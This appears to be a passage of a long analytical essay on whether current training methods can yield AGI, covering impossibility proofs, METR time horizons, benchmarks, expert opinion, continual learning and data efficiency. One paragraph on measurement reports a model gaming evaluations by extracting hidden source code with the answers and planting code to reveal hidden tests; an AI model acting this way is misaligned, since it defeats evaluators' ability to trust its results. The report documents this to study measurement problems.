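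Existing systems are a further problem for the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that today's AI fails to meet even their low standard. But if the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word, language models do far better than chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess at the word a person actually wrote would be right only once in 50,000 tries. Language models could not beat that by so much if human writing were as hard to learn as the worst cases of Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this is compatible with a very low error rate. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so a system that made one mistake in a million would still be wrong on about 10²⁹⁵ of them.

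### Could the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict D to distributions that a fast program can sample from, but Guerzhoy thinks this doesn't rescue the argument, because the restriction still admits data no person would produce, such as strings of symbols that break every rule of grammar. Human behaviour has far more structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess.

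A better repair of the proof would start from the fact that people can follow algorithms. Somebody with pen and paper can encrypt a message, and no learner can predict a good cipher's output without the key, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. But people usually write down the steps of a long calculation, and learning may become much easier if the data include those steps, as it does with parity. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, humans can't do the task either, and AGI doesn't require it. The repair would therefore have to identify an unlearnable part of human behaviour that AGI would need.

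A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. No method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a method whose bias suits a particular problem can do very well on it, as convolutional networks do on photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a good inductive bias for AGI. If AGI needs a bias that nobody has found yet, that missing technique could delay AGI for a long time, even if no theorem rules AGI out.

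A search found no published reply from van Rooij and her co-authors, though one may exist. For now, Guerzhoy's objection is enough to reject the claim of a proof. It isn't evidence that AGI is feasible, and he doesn't claim that it is.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list of logical conditions holds. SAT is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every instance quickly. But if each condition involves only two variables, a fast algorithm exists. The general hardness of SAT therefore doesn't imply that a particular instance is hard.

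A gap between the worst case and the typical case is common in computing. A comment under *Paradigms for computation* gives the sorting method quicksort as an example. Quicksort needs roughly 25 million comparisons to sort a million randomly ordered items, but about half a trillion in the worst case.

Protein folding is closer to machine learning. Predicting the shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids is NP-hard in standard formal models, yet AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to evolution, which kept only chains that fold reliably, a tiny and unusually easy subset of all possible chains. The post also warns against concluding too much from this success, because an easy subset of a hard problem may still be hard to find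 without an enormous amount of prior work. The claim that human thought is such a subset needs separate support.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, another post, overstates the case with its stronger claim that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Complexity theory can limit real systems, but only when the hard cases are the ones those systems encounter. Cryptographers, for example, design ciphers to be hard to break for nearly every key, and these ciphers hold up in practice at ordinary sizes. The parity results also concern a typical hidden subset, not just the worst one.

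### The points where gradient descent stops

A separate theorem concerns gradient descent itself. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani studied the task of finding a point where gradient descent would stop, either because the slope is zero or because every way down leads out of the permitted region. This is a much less demanding goal than finding the lowest point, which is NP-hard.

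Finding a stopping point is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. In a PLS problem, a solution must exist because a searcher can keep moving to a better option until none is left. In a PPAD problem, a solution must exist because a path with a known starting point has to end somewhere. Either search can take an astronomical number of steps, even though each step is easy. "Complete" means that the stopping-point task belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. A method that always found stopping points quickly would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. Computer scientists doubt that this is possible, partly because some problems in the class are hard if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

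How much this matters depends on the precision required. Suppose the slope changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance, the error starts at 10 and cannot go below zero, and there is no boundary in the way. With a step size of 1, each step lowers the error by at least half the square of the slope. While the slope is steeper than 0.01, each step lowers the error by at least 0.00005, so gradient descent reaches a slope of 0.01 or less within 200,000 steps. For a slope of 10⁻¹⁰, the limit rises to 2 × 10²¹ steps. Each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the limit by 100.

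The theorem implies that, if the class is as hard as it seems, no method can avoid this kind of growth on every function. Some functions are much easier. For the earlier error (w − 3)², about ten steps are enough for another decimal place. The theorem matters to someone who needs a guarantee of twenty correct digits on any function.

Developers of neural networks don't need that much precision. They stop training when the model is good enough or the money runs out, often while the error is still falling. Small random batches make each estimate of the slope noisy, so twenty digits of precision would be pointless. A very precise stopping point could also be a bad model. And since the theorem applies to every method of finding such points, it gives no reason to expect another method to train networks better than gradient descent.

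### The brain as an existence proof

People who reject impossibility claims often point to the brain. Human beings exist, so some physical process produces general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no physical system could have it, but van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program for human thought exists and claim that nobody can find it.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a more careful argument from the brain. Evolution is also a physical process, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If the usual assumption that P ≠ NP makes producing such creatures intractable, then either the assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption. He concludes that anyone who takes P ≠ NP for granted when arguing about the limits of language models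 may be assuming what they need to prove.

P ≠ NP could be true even if evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck. The conjecture concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas evolution had to succeed only once, at one problem size, and perhaps on an easy instance. There is also a selection effect, which Guerzhoy mentions. However rare intelligent life is, only creatures living where it arose can ask about it, so its appearance here is weak evidence that it was likely.

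Children are better evidence, because a selection effect can't explain why billions of them separately learn to speak and reason within a few years. A system with the right starting structure can clearly learn from a modest amount of experience. But children inherit that structure from evolution, and repeating its billions of years of search might cost more than any developer could afford.

The brain is strong evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, and it suggests that an efficient learner can exist. But the brain may not learn by gradient descent, so it doesn't show that gradient descent can produce such a learner. Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem doesn't settle this in practice, because it gives no computationally practical way to find the starting parameters it relies on. The brain's existence therefore supports AGI being possible eventually, but it is much weaker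 evidence about the next ten years.

### What a proof would need

Guerzhoy finds that many informal arguments against language models are claims about what the models can learn from a feasible amount of data. He reads LeCun's argument this way. A large enough network could represent a model of the world, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. Nobody has turned these arguments into proofs, partly because cognitive science is not developed enough to supply the definitions they would need.

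First, a formal definition of the target is missing. "Human-like" is too vague for a theorem, and it is the wrong target for AGI as defined here, because a system that does skilled people's cognitive work in an unfamiliar way would count as AGI even if its behaviour was clearly not human.

The data in the theorem would also have to resemble what developers use. Human text often spells out intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning also adds feedback, which the engineer in the thought experiment doesn't get because he or she sees only samples of human behaviour. A theorem that leaves out these steps and this feedback could be correct and still not apply to current training methods.

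Finally, the theorem would need to give a numerical bound, because growth rates alone can mislead in either direction. An algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps has exponential growth, but at n = 10,000 it takes fewer than 3 steps. One that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable, yet needs 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000. A forecaster needs to know whether the computation exceeds what developers can buy at the values of n that matter for AGI.

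The effect of such a theorem on AGI forecasts would depend on which methods it covered. If it applied only to gradient descent, AGI would have to wait for a replacement, but if it applied to all learning from data, as van Rooij and colleagues intended theirs to, AGI would have to come from something other than machine learning. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, it will happen before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

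## How strong is the evidence that current training methods are sufficient?

No one has proved whether current training methods can produce AGI, so the argument that they are sufficient relies on their past results. Models trained with these methods have improved quickly on nearly every test researchers have given them, and optimists expect this to continue until the models reach AGI. The strength of this evidence depends on what the tests measure and on how much developers had to change the training to achieve these improvements.

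### Measuring ability by task length

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Ordinary test scores, such as 70% on a coding exam, are a poor guide to what a model could do at work, so METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

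To find a model's horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks. It then runs the model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time people took. If a model completes 80% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is ten minutes, its 50% horizon is one hour, and it should complete 20% of six-hour tasks according to the curve.

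*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series. The last column of the table marks the models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, a stage introduced in 2024.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Trained to reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | no |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | no |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | yes |
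| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | yes |

The horizon doubled about eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, or once every four and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found that it doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps more often since 2024. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. This is only modest support for the trend, because the old and new suites share many tasks.

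The latest values are much less certain than the early ones. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the suite includes tasks the model fails, and few of those are left. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 hours to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound near the limit of what the suite can measure.

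Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Counting these runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, but neither choice measures what the tasks were meant to measure.

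The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for an AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the best-known jump in the series, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1, fell within that range, so it probably exaggerates the improvement. The later rise from 40 minutes to 16 hours fell outside it.

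### A broader index and a test of novelty

METR's tasks all come from software engineering and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) identifies this as an important limitation, because AI abilities differ greatly between kinds of task. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks. It combines results from many tests by assigning each test a difficulty and each model a capability that together best explain all the scores. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through a third model that took both tests. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends this "benchmark stitching" as a sounder basis for extrapolation than any single test.

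On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 167. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

A point on this index has no meaning by itself, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb for converting points into time horizons. Among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's trend. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can grade,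 and the rule of thumb comes from METR's own data.

The fastest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract game-like environments that test how efficiently a system learns new skills. People can solve all of them. At the test's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the lower score came from the neutral Standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and the higher one from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot use. When it scored 99.9%, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as human solvers.

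This result is evidence against the view that gradient-trained models can only repeat patterns from their training data. It does not make Astra an AGI, as the ARC Prize Foundation also says, because the test environments are closed and deterministic, unlike real work. The same model, with the same parameters, produced both scores, so the 37-point difference came from the software around the network. A high score is therefore evidence about the whole system, including parts that gradient descent did not train.

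### Why the record favours the middle sense

A long period of progress in which developers changed only scale would be evidence that current training methods are sufficient in the narrow sense, but the record contains no such period.

The clearest data come from a graph OpenAI published in late 2026, which shows its models' perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely pieces. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, although almost three years separate them. Over that period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. If the graph is right, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work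 done after pretraining, above all from teaching models to reason.

The graph may be partly wrong. Models split text into pieces differently, which affects the score, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts that, and the horizon rose ninetyfold, so even a large measurement error would probably leave a substantial rise. The graph also shows pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2, so it doesn't support the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

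The trend that people call scaling has always included better algorithms as well as more computing power. Forecasters often use effective compute, which multiplies computing power by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, and algorithms account for nearly half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms improved mostly through many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. This kind of progress is allowed under the middle sense but not the narrow one.

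METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives similar evidence from inside a company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and thought most of it came from using AI in the research itself. The public cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for acceleration depends on models Anthropic had not released, and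 that from public models alone one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Defenders of the narrow sense can fairly reply that "current methods" now include reinforcement learning on reasoning, and that the horizon has risen from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours in the fifteen months since o1. These methods may now be sufficient, given more computing power. But fifteen months is a short record, and it may be an unusually favourable one. A new training stage starts with a small share of the budget, so developers can at first expand it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

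It is also unclear how much of the recent gain came from the networks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Marcus argues that much of the gain probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, verification software and harnesses. He thinks this vindicates his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. If he is right about the cause, the narrow claim loses support, but the middle claim does not, since a language model that learns to use a code interpreter is an incremental change to current methods.

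### Half the time is not reliable

Marcus also complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Few employers would accept it from a programmer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes but its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. That is a large improvement in a few months, so reliability is rising on METR's tasks, though the 80% horizon started much lower than the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and its suite would need many more tasks to estimate one.

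The gap is wider outside the test suite. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed the research tasks that its staff gave them.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam considers this much better evidence than any benchmark, because the tasks are real. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for vague requests and faulty tools. Google's published data give about 9 minutes. Converting the ECI scores of current models into METR horizons would give nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as Naam's figure. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such conversions predict.

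Part of the 33-fold gap comes from measuring human time with different groups of people. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's staff know their own code. Naam notes that an expert in the exact field may be up to ten times faster, but adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold.

His point about slow growth holds at 80% reliability but not at 50%. If tasks in the first row take about 2.8 hours and those in the second about 5.7, a METR-style curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grows, going from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 80% values are less reliable because they lie well outside the range of the data, but the October one matches Naam's figure.

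The agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, probably because length is not the main thing that decides whether they succeed. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models). If an agent is bad at some kinds of work, it will fail at short tasks of those kinds too, and its 80% horizon will stay low however well it does at other work. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as its researchers learned what to delegate. This could have raised success rates if researchers learned to avoid hopeless requests, or lowered them if they became more ambitious.

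These results are evidence that a time horizon doesn't measure how much of a job a model can do. A model with a 16-hour horizon may not be able to do two days of a researcher's work. The results are not evidence of a fundamental limit, since success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Every METR task can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because OpenAI's real tasks involve some of these complications and success on them also rose quickly. But the differences do explain why AI performs so much worse at work than on the test.

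### Tests that stop discriminating

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about six months on the provider's own harness. Saturation is weaker evidence for sufficiency than it looks, because it partly reflects how people build and use tests. A test needs clear questions and answers that a computer can check, and these features make it easy for developers to train on similar problems. Questions may also leak into the training data.

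Researchers then write a harder test, and scores start near zero again. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% in March 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers chip design, law, finance, biology and other valuable fields, and the best model scores 12%. A low score on a new test mostly shows that its designers found hard tasks, so these results don't prove that current methods fall far short of AGI. A test on which scores stayed low for years while developers tried to raise them would count against sufficiency, but no prominent test that people do well on has that record so far.

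### What the experts were asked

Expert opinion seems to contradict the trends. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People often cite this result as an expert judgment against deep learning.

The question was about scaling, so the answers bear on the narrow sense. A respondent who expected AGI by 2035 through three more changes about as large as reasoning models could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The AAAI published the results in March 2025, at most a few months after the full release of o1, so the respondents had not seen most of the progress in the table of time horizons. The survey is good evidence that experts rejected pure scaling at that time, but it is weak evidence about the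 middle sense and no evidence about the broad one.

Individual experts' statements need the same care. Before he left Meta in 2025, LeCun ruled out reaching human-level AI by scaling LLMs alone, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In that remark alone, he rejects only the narrow sense, but he also plans to replace the language model altogether, which puts him against the middle sense too.

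Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says the field has now returned to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He means that scale alone will not be enough and that new ideas must come first. This view is compatible with the broad sense, but whether it conflicts with the middle sense depends on how new the ideas have to be.

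Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, stands between the two camps. He said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. But he guessed that one or two further breakthroughs would be necessary. He therefore sees a real chance that current methods are sufficient in the narrow sense, but thinks they probably aren't. He accepts the middle sense only if the breakthroughs he has in mind are something like reasoning models rather than a new kind of learning.

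Amodei expects Nobel-level models so soon that there is hardly any time for a new paradigm, which commits him to the view that current methods are sufficient in at least the middle sense. Marcus is the firmest in denying that they are sufficient in the narrow sense. But he counts language models with symbolic tools as partly his own idea, so he and an optimist could disagree only about what to call the same future system.

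Nearly all of these people could therefore agree that scale alone is probably not enough, but they disagree about how much is missing. More data has not settled the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions. Financial interest may play a part on both sides, since Amodei sells language models and LeCun has founded a company to build an alternative.

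Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company with a large stake in current methods, think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then.

### From checkable tasks to judgement

All the strong trends concern tasks with checkable results. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, because it needs many attempts and a quick, reliable check of each one. Tests can check code and proof checkers can check formal proofs, and unsurprisingly, programming and mathematics have advanced fastest. But much skilled work can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can tell the same day whether a manager hired the right person or a scientist chose the right problem.

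METR tried to measure this gap in November 2026 with an update of its evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

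These are two small tests from a single date, so they don't show whether performance is improving, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that a low first score can mean very little. They do show where the main uncertainty lies. AGI also has to do work that nobody can grade automatically, and the record so far establishes rapid progress only on work that can be graded that way.

Training on checkable problems already shows some carry-over to messier work. OpenAI's agents became more successful at real research tasks, most of which are messier than anything in METR's original suite. If this training also teaches models to plan, notice their own mistakes and weigh evidence, judgement may lag only a year or two behind coding, and the middle sense of sufficiency is probably true. If it does not, developers will need a way to train judgement without quick feedback, and nobody has yet shown one that works at scale.

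## Which missing techniques could hold AGI back?

Current methods do not train judgement well without quick feedback. Critics also point out that models stop learning when companies release them, need far more data than people do, learn little from a single long task, and may be unable to form new concepts. If AGI requires overcoming one of these weaknesses and current methods cannot do it, then a technique is missing. The effect on a forecast depends on whether gradient descent causes the weakness and whether a system could do skilled work despite it.

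### Learning after release

A network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, even when one set of parameters could handle both. For example, suppose a model has two inputs and two parameters, a and b, and its output is a times the first input plus b times the second. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, gradient descent raises both parameters equally until they reach 1, which solves task A. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the right output is 3. Because the second input is 0, b has no effect on the output, so gradient descent changes only a, which rises to 3. The model now gets task B right, but its output for task A is 3 + 1 = 4, which is off by 2, the same size of error as before any training.

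The values a = 3 and b = −1 would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if training alternates between A and B. It did not reach them here because training on task B reduced only the error on B. The damage also depends on how much the inputs used by the two tasks overlap. If task A had used only the second input, training on B would not have affected it.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, it still happens in large language models, and some evidence suggests that bigger models forget more. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing learning between two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

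A network that trains for long enough on changing data can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses, and trained each network on one task after another, with 1,200 pictures per task. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy on each new task meant that the network was learning less well. Networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

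A simulated ant-like robot trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed more severely. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output. A unit that always outputs zero usually also has a slope of zero, so gradient descent cannot revive it.

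Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps gradient descent and adds one operation. For each unit, the program tracks the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing connections, which indicates how much the rest of the network uses it. Every so often, the program gives the least-used unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing connections to zero, so that the network's behaviour changes as little as possible. It then doesn't replace that unit again until the unit has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. This was enough to keep the image networks learning, and the robot also kept improving when a mild penalty on large parameters was added.

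Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough, because the replacement is random and uses no gradient. But they also write that, with such additions, deep networks trained by gradient descent can stay plastic, apparently indefinitely. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large parameters was enough to keep a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, and this penalty only changes the error that gradient descent minimizes. Loss of plasticity therefore does not meet the test for a fundamental limit. The experiments don't show how well the remedies work in large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much.

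Some prominent people think continual learning is a serious barrier anyway. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. According to Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks it is wasteful that companies use most of a language model's computing power to run it for users while the model learns nothing from that use. Dario Amodei replied in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

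As 2026 ends, released models still learn in batches. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), notes that by 29 October no model Epoch had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. Anthropic may have an unreleased solution, but Amodei's remark alone is weak evidence of one. Developers also freeze the parameters partly by choice. As Transformer points out, malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation.

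The practical question is how well a frozen model can work with substitutes, such as a long context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. The largest windows held one to two million tokens (mostly words or parts of words) when Transformer described them. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, two million tokens would cover four to six months of full-time work. But a model's own reasoning takes up far more room than a person's reading, and one long task can use a million tokens, so the window might fill up within days.

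External memory has no such limit. The model writes notes or searches a database, as Epoch AI's mathematics agent does with its persistent memory tool. Notes can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but an editor who has worked on a magazine for a year also has a sense of what suits it, and it isn't clear how much of that would fit in notes. Companies can also train small sets of extra parameters on top of a frozen model, which works for minor updates but not for large changes of skill. Periodic retraining can add new fields, but a company can hardly retrain its main model for every customer.

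Gradient descent partly causes this problem, because it overwrites old knowledge when the training error is measured only on new data. Retraining on old examples, adding parameters and randomly replacing some units all reduce the damage, and all still use gradient descent. But no version of these methods is yet cheap and safe enough to run every day for every user.

### Learning from less data

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words from birth to adulthood. A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, 50,000 to a million times as many.

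One explanation that defenders of current methods give for this gap is that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, whereas a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have stored the learned knowledge in the genome. It may have stored a better way to learn, such as a good set of goals to guide the brain's learning. That would explain the gap, but developers would still have to find those goals to close it.

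Another explanation is that people also learn from their senses. Counting sensory data raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel thinks the extra data matter little, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But this shows only that no single sense is essential, since someone who cannot see still learns a great deal from touch and sound.

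A third explanation, which Abram Demski gives in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is that larger models need less data and today's models may be too small. The Chinchilla scaling law allows a rough check. It models error as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as the network grows and one that shrinks in proportion to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of data. If developers have split their computing budget optimally between network size and data, the first term is about 0.8 times the second. An infinitely large network would reduce the first term to zero, so the second could grow to 1.8 times its size without raising the total error. The network would then need 1.8^(1/0.28) times less data, a factor of between 8 and 9. Patel rounds this to 10, which is far less than the 50,000-fold gap.

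The formula describes only one training method, though, in which a standard network is trained on mostly fresh text, and nobody has tested it anywhere near infinite size. BabyLM, the competition to train language models on about as much text as a person learns from, changes that method. Its main track allows 100 million words, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, or several billion words. If entrants really match GPT-2, as Demski reports, better architectures and repeated training on the same text have reduced the text needed to reach that level by a factor of more than ten.

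BabyLM has not shown that the data savings continue at higher levels. Part of the remaining gap will never close, because a model has to read the case law of fifty countries to know it, and no human lawyer knows that much. A fairer test would be how much data a system needs to learn one more profession once it can read and reason. Patel thinks it still needs far too much. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a practice task that a student would do once or twice. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Developers of self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of life count as preparation.

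Patel suspects that models have improved mostly through more and better data, with little progress in sample efficiency. His evidence is that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that rivals can copy data by querying a competitor's model but cannot copy its training tricks that way. The inference is weak, because tricks also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

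Developers can make up for poor sample efficiency with money. A company trains a model once and then runs it billions of times, so it can justify training on all the public code in the world, even though nobody would train a programmer who needed to read that much. This works for common tasks but not where the data do not exist, as in a new field or inside one firm's unusual software. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

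We have little reason so far to attribute the gap in data efficiency to gradient descent. BabyLM shows that architecture and training procedure account for part of it, and if the brain's advantage comes from better goals, gradient descent could train a network on those goals too. To show that the algorithm is responsible, someone would have to hold the architecture, data and goal fixed and show that another learning rule needs much less data.

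### One grade after hours of work

Suppose an AI agent works on a program for six hours, and the only feedback it gets is that the program failed its final test. The cause may be one bad decision in the second hour, but the simplest form of reinforcement learning does not identify that decision. It makes everything the agent did in that attempt less likely, including the good decisions. Credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused the result, happens only statistically, as these errors average out over many attempts.

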